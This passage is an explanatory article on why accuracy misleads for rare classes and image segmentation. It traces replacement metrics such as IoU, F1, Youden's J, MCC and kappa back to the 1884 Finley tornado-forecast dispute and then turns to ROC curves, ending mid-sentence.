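# Why accuracy misleads for rare classes and for pixels, and which metrics and losses replace it

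## What accuracy measures and how it hides a rare class

Accuracy is the share of decisions that a classifier gets right. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for example by marking a scan as showing a tumour or not, or a payment as fraudulent or honest. Machine-learning researchers report accuracy more often than any other measure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among the papers with two-class classifiers, about 56% reported accuracy at the International Conference on Machine Learning, 61% at a conference on fairness and accountability, and 34% at a conference on health.

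Accuracy misleads when one class is rare, including when a program labels every pixel of an image and the object of interest fills only a few of them. If 1% of cases are tumours or frauds, a program that never finds one can still score 99%. Weather forecasters, physicians, statisticians and computer-vision researchers have proposed different replacements. Some metrics ignore the easy negative cases, some assess a classifier across all its decision thresholds, and others assign a weight to each kind of error or measure how much the predicted and true shapes overlap. Researchers have also changed the losses, the quantities that a model minimises during training.

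### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

Most classifiers work in two stages (Ferrer, 2022, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*). The classifier first gives each case a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the case belongs to the class one wants to detect, called the positive class. It then flags every case whose score reaches a threshold. Here, the positive class is the rare one. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are truly positive.

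Comparing the decisions with the truth yields four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Truly negative | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

The basic measures are ratios of these counts.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly positive cases that the classifier finds. Medical papers use the word sensitivity, and others write "true positive rate".
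- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly negative cases that the classifier wrongly flags. One minus this rate is the specificity.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Its medical name is positive predictive value.

Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false positive rate only the bottom row, so neither depends on the number of cases in the other row. Precision is computed from a column, so it depends on both rows. Lowering the threshold flags more cases, so recall and the false positive rate rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls.

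### A worked example with 10,000 cases

In a set of 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative. One classifier never flags any of them. Another is a fairly good detector, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 99.0% | undefined |
| Detector | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 94.95% | 15.4% |

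The detector finds 90 of the 100 positive cases, yet its accuracy is lower than that of a rule that finds none. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, computed almost the same example for a detector with 80% recall and got an accuracy of 94.9%. Finding ten more of the 100 positive cases therefore raises accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The reason is visible once accuracy is split by class. Write π for the base rate and N for the number of cases. The true positives then number recall × πN, and the true negatives specificity × (1 − π)N. Adding them and dividing by N gives

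accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity.

The detector's accuracy is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.009 + 0.9405 = 0.9495, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Raising recall from 0 to 1 would add only one percentage point to accuracy, while raising the false positive rate by one point would lower accuracy by 0.99 points. As the base rate approaches zero, so does the first term. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) notes that accuracy then converges to the specificity, so the ability to detect the rare event no longer affects it. In *Imbalanced Datasets*, Hoens and Chawla (2013) give an example with 9,999 negatives for each positive, where a rule that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

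A detector is more accurate than the empty rule of never flagging only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, meaning its precision exceeds 50%. Never flagging has an accuracy of 1 − π, and subtracting this from the detector's accuracy leaves (TP − FP) / N. With a recall of 90% and a base rate of 1%, a detector would need a false positive rate below 0.91%. In an example from Google's machine-learning course, true and false positives are equal. A model examines 100 tumours, 9 of them malignant, and finds one malignancy, misses eight and raises one false alarm. Its accuracy is 91%, the same as calling every tumour benign.

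In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) held that a psychological test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that the published literature made this hard or impossible to check for the great majority of tests. Their criterion is hard to meet for rare conditions, and it still counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

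### Precision at a given base rate

The two class-wise rates and the base rate also fix the precision. The detector's true positives make up a share π × recall of all cases and its false positives a share (1 − π) × false positive rate, so

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate].

Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are true, which in the example is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 15.4%, or 90 of 585. The detector is wrong on one negative in twenty, but there are 99 negatives for each positive, so false alarms far outnumber true ones.

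The same detector looks quite different when only the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | Detector's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 94.95% | 99.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 1.8% |

Accuracy rises slightly from the top of the table to the bottom, while the alarms become nearly useless. Baygin and colleagues found the same pattern for a classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. When the base rate dropped from 50% to 0.1%, its precision fell from 88.9% to 0.8% and its accuracy rose from 85% to 90%.

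*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives approximate figures for tools that courts and others use to predict violence. If such a tool ranks people by risk equally well everywhere, its "high-risk" label is right about 70% of the time where half the people go on to offend, about 25% where a tenth do, and about 10% where 3% do. A precision measured in one population is therefore a poor guide to precision in another until someone corrects it for the new base rate. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) lists skipping this correction among the pitfalls of medical image classification.

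*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that recall and the false positive rate do not change with the base rate, but this holds only as long as the positives and negatives are the same kinds of cases as before. If a hospital moves a detector from patients with symptoms to the general public, the tumours may be smaller and harder to see. Recall then drops, and the correction formula needs the new value.

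### Why a sound model may never flag the rare class

A classifier usually labels a case positive when the predicted probability of the positive class reaches 0.5, and for a rare class it often stays below that. Calibrated probabilities average to the base rate, so at a base rate of 1%, a case reaches 0.5 only if its features make it about fifty times as likely to be positive as the average case. If the features do not separate the classes that sharply, the model flags nothing, even though its probabilities are correct.

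"Sound" here means calibrated, so that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, ice forms on about one in ten of the occasions to which a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of ice. Road icing is an example of a rare class. In the evaluation data of *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), about 0.9% of cases were positive, so a model that never warned of ice would have been about 99.1% accurate. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A model that can extract nothing from its inputs minimises this loss by giving every case the base rate, which is low for a rare class.

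Economists saw this effect in survey data. Cramer's 1998 discussion paper, *Predictive Performance of the Binary Logit Model in Unbalanced Samples*, examines the logit model, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The model always gives the rarer outcome lower predicted probabilities, and the gap widens as the fit worsens. Cramer lists the "percentage correctly predicted", which is accuracy, among the diagnostics that this distorts.

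*MIRROR* (2026) trained a neural network to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays and tested it on 12,000 images. At a threshold of 0.5, the network never flagged 11 of the 14 findings, including cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, which was present in 2.7% of the images. Recall for cardiomegaly was therefore zero, yet accuracy works out at 97.3%. The network had learned something about the condition, because it scored a random image with an enlarged heart above a random image without one 83% of the time. The model was weak, trained briefly on 7,200 very small images, so this result is little evidence of how often good systems fail in this way. It does show that a model can rank cases well without making useful decisions. *MIRROR* recommends setting a separate threshold for each finding before building a larger network.

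Lowering the threshold finds more of the rare class but also adds false positives. In *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026), a model predicted which users would seek help within a year. Of the 4,902 users with a known outcome, 6.0% did. The model flagged almost nobody at a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 6.0% caught most of the users who sought help but also flagged many who did not.

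Provost's *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, a workshop paper from 2000, traced the habit of using 0.5 as the classification threshold to two assumptions. The first is that the goal is to maximize accuracy, and the second is that the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the training data. If both hold, 0.5 is the right threshold, since a case above it is more likely positive than negative, and labelling everything with the majority class is often sensible. Provost objected that with a rare class at least one of the assumptions is almost certainly false, and that leaving the threshold alone "may well be a critical mistake".

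### An image as thousands of decisions

All of this also applies to image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. An image of 512 by 512 pixels requires 262,144 decisions, most of them about background. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead photographs, describes the standard scoring, in which a pixel is correct if its predicted class matches the true one, whatever the predicted probability. A correct pixel predicted at 0.55 therefore counts as much as one at 0.99, although cross-entropy gives the first a loss of about 0.60 and the second about 0.01.

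### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is adequate only when both kinds of error are equally bad and the base rate in the test data equals the base rate in use.

Flores and colleagues assign a cost c to each false positive and 1 − c to each false negative. When c is one half, accuracy equals one minus twice the average cost per case, so ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by cost with both kinds of error weighted equally. In criminal sentencing, they point out, equal weighting would make a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release equally bad.

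If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, accuracy correctly ranks the rule that never flags above the detector, because the rule makes 100 mistakes on the 10,000 cases and the detector makes 505. If a missed case is as bad as k false alarms, the detector's mistakes are equivalent to 10k + 495 false alarms and the rule's to 100k, so the detector is better when k exceeds 5.5. Few people who screen for cancer or fraud would set k lower than that.

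The base rate matters because developers often test on data with a higher share of positives than occurs in actual use. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, the detector scores 92.5% and never flagging scores 50%. At the 1% base rate of actual use, never flagging scores 99%, which is higher than the detector's score. Accuracy estimates the chance of a correct prediction, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) observes, so it depends on the class proportions of the data set.

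Even when all errors are equally serious, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, recommends accuracy only if the class proportions in the data match those of the target population and the user does not want to compensate for imbalance. Flores and colleagues add that the people affected should agree on the trade-off between errors, and judge that these conditions are rarely met in practice.

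Even where the conditions hold, an accuracy figure needs the base rate beside it. Ferrer's score includes this comparison by dividing a system's average cost by that of the best rule that gives every case the same answer. A value above 1 means that the user would do better without the system. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the detector in the example has an error rate of 5.05%, compared with 1% for never flagging, so its ratio is 5.05. If a miss costs as much as fifty false alarms, the ratio is 0.20.

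## Tornado forecasts and the first replacements for percent correct, 1884 to 1979

People have compared forecasters with a rule that always gives the same answer since 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day that spring, Finley marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Depending on the month and the length of the forecast period, between 94.3% and 98.6% of the forecasts were correct.

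Three critics replied within six months, each with a different score. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled Finley's results into a single table and showed that the critics had defined many of the measures used today, decades before the people they are now named after.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
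| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (28 tornado forecasts and 2,680 forecasts of no tornado), an accuracy of 96.6%. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts came true, and more than half would have had to come true for him to beat that rule.

Finley's accuracy could hardly have been low, however poor his tornado forecasts were. In *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, Beh (2024) kept the table's totals fixed and calculated the range of possible accuracy. If all 100 tornado forecasts had been wrong, Finley would still have scored 94.6%. If they had correctly predicted all 51 tornadoes, he would have scored 98.25%, less than a tenth of a point above the score for never forecasting a tornado.

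A month after Finley's paper, a letter in *Science* signed only "G" objected that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. G wanted to measure an expert by how much the expert outperformed such a person. Beh suspects that G was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, but has found nothing to confirm it.

### Gilbert's ratio, now called IoU

Gilbert replied under his own name in September 1884. In Gilbert's *Finley's Tornado Predictions*, the fallacy lies in treating forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. Gilbert's first remedy was to drop the easy cases. His "ratio of verification" divides the hits by the number of occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

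TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228.

The 2,680 correct negatives play no part in it. The blank forecast has no hits, so it scores 0 / 51 = 0.

Gilbert was not satisfied with the ratio because it depends on how common the event is. If "no tornado" is treated as the event to forecast, the same table gives 2,680 / 2,775 = 0.966, even though the forecaster's skill has not changed.

His second score therefore removes the hits that luck alone would produce. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random could expect

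e = (TP + FP)(TP + FN) / N = 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.82 hits.

Gilbert credited the forecaster's skill with only the remaining 26.18 hits, and subtracted e from the top and the bottom of the ratio:

(TP − e) / (TP + FP + FN − e) = 26.18 / 121.18 = 0.216.

With the classes swapped, the result is again 0.216.

The correction is much smaller for rare events than for common ones, because few hits on a rare event come from luck. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton applied Gilbert's second score to forecasts made at Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts early in 1889. Of 99 forecasts of fair weather, 85 were right, and the weather was fair on 103 of the 154 occasions. Gilbert's first ratio would be 85 / 117 = 0.73. Random forecasts would have scored 66.2 hits on average, and subtracting these from both the numerator and the denominator lowers the score to 0.37.

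H. Allen Hazen disputed Gilbert's way of counting in an 1887 paper, *Verification of Tornado Predictions*. He applied the first ratio to Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and found 8 successes, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, or 15%. Hazen objected that a tornado five miles outside the predicted district counts twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. Similarly, if rain covers almost all of the predicted district and extends slightly into the districts on either side, the ratio is one in three, although Hazen thought any rational system would allow at least 90%. He gave partial credit according to distance, which raised the June score to 49%. That figure depends on weights that were his own working guess, but his objection about near misses applies to any score that counts each district, or each pixel, separately.

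Others have since reinvented Gilbert's first ratio. The botanist Paul Jaccard used it to compare the plants of different places, dividing the number of species found in both by the number found in either. Williams, in *Jaccard's Generic Coefficient and Coefficient of Floral Community*, traces the idea to Jaccard's studies of Alpine valleys in Switzerland, published between 1902 and 1941. In 1949 the meteorologists Palmer and Allen, whose data were dominated by cases in which rain was neither forecast nor observed, arrived at the same formula and called it the threat score. Donaldson and colleagues named it the critical success index in 1975. Computer-vision researchers call it intersection over union, or IoU, and calculate it by dividing the number of pixels that are both predicted and true by the number that are either. Meteorologists still use Gilbert's chance-corrected version, which they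 call the Gilbert skill score or equitable threat score.

### Dice, van Rijsbergen and F1

A close relative of Gilbert's ratio came from ecology. In 1945 the American ecologist Lee Dice wanted to measure how often two species occur together. One could take the share of species A's sites that also have species B, or the share of B's sites that also have A, and the two can differ widely. Dice combined them by doubling the number of shared sites and dividing by the sum of the two species' sites. Czekanowski had used this formula in 1913, and Sørensen published it again in 1948. With forecasts and tornadoes in place of the two species, it reads

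2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 56 / 151 = 0.371.

The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen reached the same quantity in 1979 while looking for a way to judge document searches. He compared the set of documents a search returns with the set of relevant documents, counted the documents that belong to only one set, and divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Finley had 72 false alarms and 23 misses, or 95 mismatches, among 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes, so the error is 95 / 151 = 0.629. One minus this error is 0.371, the score now called F1.

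F1 is also the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a rule that always predicts the rare class gets a low F1. If Finley had forecast a tornado every time, his recall would have been 100% and his precision 1.8%. The ordinary average of the two is 51%, while their harmonic mean is 3.6%.

Van Rijsbergen's measure came in a general form, for users who care more about one of the two quantities. If recall matters β times as much as precision, the score is

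Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 2, Finley's forecasts score 0.461, higher than their F1 because their recall (54.9%) is better than their precision (28%).

For any one table of forecasts and outcomes, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). F1 therefore rises with IoU, so the two scores always rank forecasters in the same order. F1 is larger unless both are 0 or both are 1, so an F1 from one paper can't be compared directly with an IoU from another.

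### Peirce's two witnesses and Youden's J

The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed an alternative to Gilbert's scores in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, published in *Science* in November 1884. Peirce imagined two witnesses who are asked whether a tornado will come. One is infallible and answers a fraction i of the questions. The other knows nothing, answers the rest, and says "tornado" a fraction j of the time, whatever the weather.

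All false alarms then come from the ignorant witness, so the false positive rate is (1 − i)j. The infallible witness catches every tornado put to it, and the ignorant one catches some by luck, so recall is i + (1 − i)j. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

i = recall − false positive rate = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

Finley's results are thus what one would expect if the infallible witness answered 52.3% of the questions and the ignorant one answered the rest, calling a tornado 5.5% of the time. Peirce used this share, i, as the measure of success. The blank forecast scores 0 because its recall and false positive rate are both 0. Forecasting a tornado every time also scores 0, because both rates are 1.

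Peirce's score corrects for the base rate by dividing the correct forecasts in each class by the size of that class. A forecaster cannot gain by favouring the common class, since each point of recall counts as much as each point of specificity. But the score penalises false alarms only lightly when the event is rare. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, with the same hits and misses, Peirce's score would have fallen from 0.523 to 0.497, whereas Gilbert's first ratio would have fallen from 0.228 to 0.144. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that for rare events Peirce's score tends towards recall.

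Physicians know this score as Youden's J. In *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, Youden (1950) wanted an objective way to rate medical tests that only partly separate diseased people from healthy ones, and to decide whether two tests really differ. The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals recall minus the false positive rate. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a test with equal true and false positive rates scores 0 (Weisstein, *Youden's J Statistic*).

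Anyone who uses J to choose a threshold implicitly accepts a ratio between the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objected that this ratio depends on the prevalence and doubted that it matches what the decision maker wants. In the tornado table, each miss lowers J by 1/51 and each false alarm by 1/2,752, so one missed tornado weighs as much as 54 false alarms. If tornadoes had been ten times as common, a miss would have weighed only about as much as four and a half false alarms, although a missed tornado would do the same damage.

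Balanced accuracy, a name that became common only in the 2000s, is J rescaled to (1 + J) / 2, which equals the mean of recall and specificity. Finley's forecasts score 0.761 and the blank forecast scores 0.5, so Finley's score is much less impressive than it sounds to a reader who assumes a baseline of 0.

### Doolittle's score, MCC and kappa

Myrick Doolittle, a mathematician, presented a third reply to a society in Washington in December 1884. Doolittle reasoned that success grows both with the share of tornadoes that were forecast (recall) and with the share of tornado forecasts that came true (precision), so he multiplied them: 0.549 × 0.280 = 0.154. He then removed Gilbert's 1.82 lucky hits from every term:

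(26.18 / 49.18) × (26.18 / 98.18) = 0.142.

Doolittle concluded from these two numbers that 92.3% of Finley's success with tornado forecasts was due to skill and 7.7% to chance. For the "no tornado" forecasts, he attributed only 14.7% to skill. The split depends on Doolittle's decision to measure success by that product, but it shows the problem with Finley's 96.6%, which came almost entirely from the forecasts that needed the least skill.

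Written in counts, the score is

(TP × TN − FP × FN)² / [(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

This is the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes when both are coded as 0 or 1. The statistician Karl Pearson derived the same quantity in 1904 as the "mean square contingency". Squaring loses the sign, so a forecaster who was wrong every single time would also score 1. The biochemist Brian Matthews used the unsquared correlation in 1975 to compare predictions of an enzyme's folded structure with the structure that X-ray work had revealed. It is now called the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

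MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] = 0.377.

For the blank forecast, TP + FP is zero, so the MCC formula divides zero by zero. MCC is undefined here because correlation is undefined for a forecast that never varies. Software commonly reports 0 in this case.

MCC combines Peirce's score with a second difference, which Clayton proposed in the 1920s. Peirce's score compares how often Finley forecast a tornado when one came and when none came. Clayton's compares how often a tornado came when Finley forecast one and when he didn't: 28/100 − 23/2,703 = 0.271. Multiplying Peirce's 0.523 by Clayton's 0.271 gives Doolittle's score, 0.142, and MCC is its square root. A forecaster with good recall but many false alarms scores high on Peirce's difference and low on Clayton's, and MCC falls between them.

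In 1888 Doolittle produced one more score by applying Gilbert's correction to accuracy itself. Given 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes, random forecasting would be right on 1.82 tornado forecasts and 2,653.82 "no tornado" forecasts, 2,655.6 in all. Finley was right 2,708 times, and the most anyone could reach is 2,803. The share of the possible improvement that Finley achieved is

(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.355.

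Doolittle did not recommend the 1888 score. He considered it worthless to average the success rates of such different kinds of forecast, and wrote that removing chance from the average only makes its worthlessness "less apparent". Heidke proposed the same score in 1926 for checking storm warnings, and meteorologists call it the Heidke skill score. The psychologist Jacob Cohen arrived at it in 1960 as a measure of how well two judges agree when sorting the same cases into categories. Two psychiatrists who both call nearly everyone healthy will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa subtracts that agreement. Beh equates kappa with Doolittle's 1885 score, but kappa matches the 1888 score. On the tornado table, kappa is 0.355 and the 1885 score is 0.142.

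These measures were invented repeatedly because their inventors worked in different fields and read different journals. Beh thinks that Pearson and his fellow statistician Francis Galton probably never heard of the tornado dispute in American publications. Even meteorologists forgot the early papers. Murphy, a specialist in checking forecasts, did not know about Doolittle's 1888 score until he began his historical study.

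### The scores side by side

The table compares Finley's forecasts with the two rules that need no knowledge of the weather. The number of hits expected by chance is e, and D is TP × TN − FP × FN.

| Score | Formula | Finley | "No tornado" every time | "Tornado" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| IoU (Gilbert's first ratio) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
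| F1 or Dice | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.371 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Gilbert's corrected ratio | (TP − e) / (TP + FP + FN − e) | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa (Doolittle 1888) | 2D / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)] | 0.355 | 0 | 0 |
| Youden's J (Peirce) | recall − false positive rate | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.761 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doolittle 1885 | MCC² | 0.142 | undefined | undefined |
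| MCC | D / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.377 | undefined | undefined |

Only accuracy ranks the blank forecast above Finley's. The other scores range from 0.142 to 0.761 on the same forecasts, so a value means little unless the reader knows its formula and what a no-skill forecast would get.

IoU and F1 ignore correct negatives, so the blank forecast gets no credit for its 2,752 calm occasions. But neither metric corrects for hits that occur by chance. Forecasting a tornado every time scores just above zero on both only because tornadoes are rare. If they occurred half the time, the same rule would have an F1 of 0.67.

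Gilbert's corrected ratio and kappa both subtract the successes expected from issuing the same number of tornado forecasts at random. Kappa equals twice the corrected ratio divided by one plus the corrected ratio, the same formula that converts IoU to F1. The two scores therefore always rank any two forecasters in the same order.

J and balanced accuracy use the correct negatives but give each class equal weight, so the large number of calm occasions cannot inflate them. Neither measures precision directly, so J is 0.523 for Finley's forecasts even though nearly three quarters of his tornado forecasts were false alarms. MCC uses all four counts and is low when either precision or recall is poor. After 2020, researchers disputed which of these scores to trust when the base rate changes.

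### Doubts about any single number

The scores can also disagree about which of two forecasters did better. Beh computed several of them for each of Finley's months, and two of the periods with eight-hour forecasts come out in opposite orders:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | IoU | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11 | 14 | 3 | 44% | 79% | 0.393 | 0.771 |
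| May | 8 | 2 | 6 | 80% | 57% | 0.500 | 0.568 |

Both periods had 14 tornadoes. In April Finley caught more of them but also gave many false alarms, and J is higher for April. In May he gave few false alarms but missed twice as many tornadoes, and IoU is higher for May. Deciding which month was better requires a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

In 1893 the climatologist Wladimir Köppen called Gilbert's and Peirce's measures "ingenious" but one-sided. He wrote that finding a number no one could fault for the worth of a forecast was almost as impossible as putting a number on the value of a person or a nation. He preferred to tabulate the weather that followed each kind of forecast. For Hamburg in the summer of 1883, he compared temperature forecasts made a month ahead with daily ones. Cold weather followed 50% of the month-ahead "warm" forecasts and 54% of the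 "cold" ones, so these forecasts carried almost no information. For the daily forecasts, the shares were 8% and 95%. Tabulating Finley's forecasts the same way shows that a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others, so he had real skill. Comparing his 96.6% correct with the 98.2% for never forecasting a tornado hides that skill.

When asked to extend his score to three or more kinds of event, Doolittle answered that "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution of such a problem". His objection also applies to two kinds of event, as April and May show. In medical statistics, Berkson (1947) similarly argued in *Cost-Utility as a Measure of the Efficiency of a Test* that a test which divides people into two groups needs two numbers, one for the cases it finds and another for its false positives. Youden published his single index three years later.

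### Judging forecasts by profit and loss

Peirce had already sketched another way out in the last lines of his 1884 paper. Let p be the saving from a tornado that was correctly forecast and l the loss from a false alarm, such as the cost of needless preparations. The average profit per forecast is then

(p × TP − l × FP) / N.

For Finley this is (28p − 72l) / 2,803, which is positive if a correct warning saves more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times what a false alarm costs. The blank forecast always yields zero because nobody prepares. If a correct warning saves ten times what a false alarm costs, Finley's forecasts are clearly worth having, even though they are less accurate than the blank forecast. Modern cost-based measures such as net benefit use the same subtraction.

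W. S. Nichols developed the idea further in 1890, using rain as the example and assigning gains and losses to preparing and not preparing in both wet and dry weather. Nichols valued a forecast only for what it adds to the decisions people would otherwise make from experience and the look of the sky. By this standard, a forecaster who only matches what any farmer already knows adds no value, however often the forecasts are right.

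Nichols also saw that the greater the benefit of a correct warning relative to the harm of a false one, the lower the probability needed to justify a warning. A probability high enough for a tornado warning might be too low for a forecast of ordinary rain. The same reasoning supports moving a classifier's threshold away from 0.5. By Peirce's formula, a warning is worthwhile on average when the probability of a tornado exceeds l / (p + l), where p is the benefit of a correct warning and l is the harm of a false one. If p is ten times l, this threshold is 9%.

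According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, the head of the Signal Corps ordered an end to tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed the forecasts would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. Beh notes that the Weather Bureau's regulations still prohibited them in 1905 and that the ban lasted until 1938. On Finley's 1884 figures, ending the forecasts makes sense in Peirce's terms only if the benefit of a correct warning was less than about 2.6 times the loss from a false alarm.

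## ROC and precision-recall curves, 1998 to 2026

Peirce's profit calculation requires the value of a correct warning and the cost of a false alarm, and people who build classifiers often know neither. For most of the 1990s, machine-learning researchers avoided the problem by ranking their programs on accuracy. Drummond's *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* traces the habit to the years after 1988, when the UCI repository, a shared collection of test data, made such comparisons easy.

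Two papers from 1998 helped turn researchers against accuracy. Miroslav Kubat, Robert Holte and Stan Matwin described the difficulties they met while building a detector for oil spills. Foster Provost, Tom Fawcett and Ron Kohavi examined the use of accuracy to compare learning algorithms.

### Oil spills and lookalikes

Oil damps small waves on the sea surface, so a spill appears as a dark patch in a satellite radar image. Calm water and algae can produce similar patches. Kubat, Holte and Matwin trained classifiers to tell spills from lookalikes for a Canadian monitoring system that was about to enter field tests, but they had few genuine spills to train on. *Simplicial SMOTE* (2025), which reuses the data, lists 41 spills and 896 lookalikes, with 49 measurements for each.

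A detector that never reported a spill would be 95.6% accurate on these cases. One that found 35 of the 41 spills and raised 90 false alarms would be 89.8% accurate. The team therefore used the geometric mean of recall and specificity, √(recall × specificity), which is 0 for the first detector and 0.88 for the second. Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial site, still uses the oil data to teach this measure.

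The geometric mean describes a classifier at one threshold. An agency with five aircraft can check more alarms than an agency with one, so the two need different thresholds, and the developers may not know which agency will use the system. A ROC curve shows the classifier's performance at every threshold.

### Building a ROC curve from six cases

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) method comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well a receiver can separate a signal from noise. Provost and Fawcett note in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that the method was already common in medical diagnosis when machine-learning researchers took it up.

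Sorting the cases by score and lowering the threshold past them one at a time produces the curve. For example, suppose a classifier ranks two positives (P) and four negatives (N) in the order N P N P N N, from highest score to lowest.

| Cases flagged | Last case added | TP | FP | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | N | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
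| 2 | P | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | N | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | P | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | N | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 6 | N | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The ROC curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. As the threshold falls, each positive moves the curve up and each negative moves it to the right. A perfect ranking goes straight up to the top left corner and then across, while random scores stay close to the diagonal. Cases with equal scores must be counted in the same step, because otherwise the curve would depend on the order in which the software lists them.

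The area under this curve, AUROC, is 0.625. The curve has a height of 0 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, 0.5 over the second quarter and 1 over the remaining half, which gives 0 + 0.125 + 0.5. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Two positives and four negatives make eight pairs, and the positive has the higher score in five of them, which again gives 5 / 8 = 0.625. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

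This calculation does not depend on the base rate, so AUROC would still be 0.625 if the test set contained ten copies of each negative. In *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, Macskassy and Provost regard this as an advantage of ROC curves over precision-recall curves.

### The 1998 case against accuracy

Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, used ROC curves to check whether accuracy comparisons support the conclusions researchers draw from them. The most accurate classifier might still be the best choice when error costs differ or class proportions change, if it were the best under all conditions. Its ROC curve would then dominate the others, meaning that it would lie on or above every other curve at each false positive rate.

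They chose ten data sets from the UCI repository, each with at least 250 cases and a decision-tree accuracy below 95%, and generally treated the less common class as positive. On each set they trained several kinds of program:

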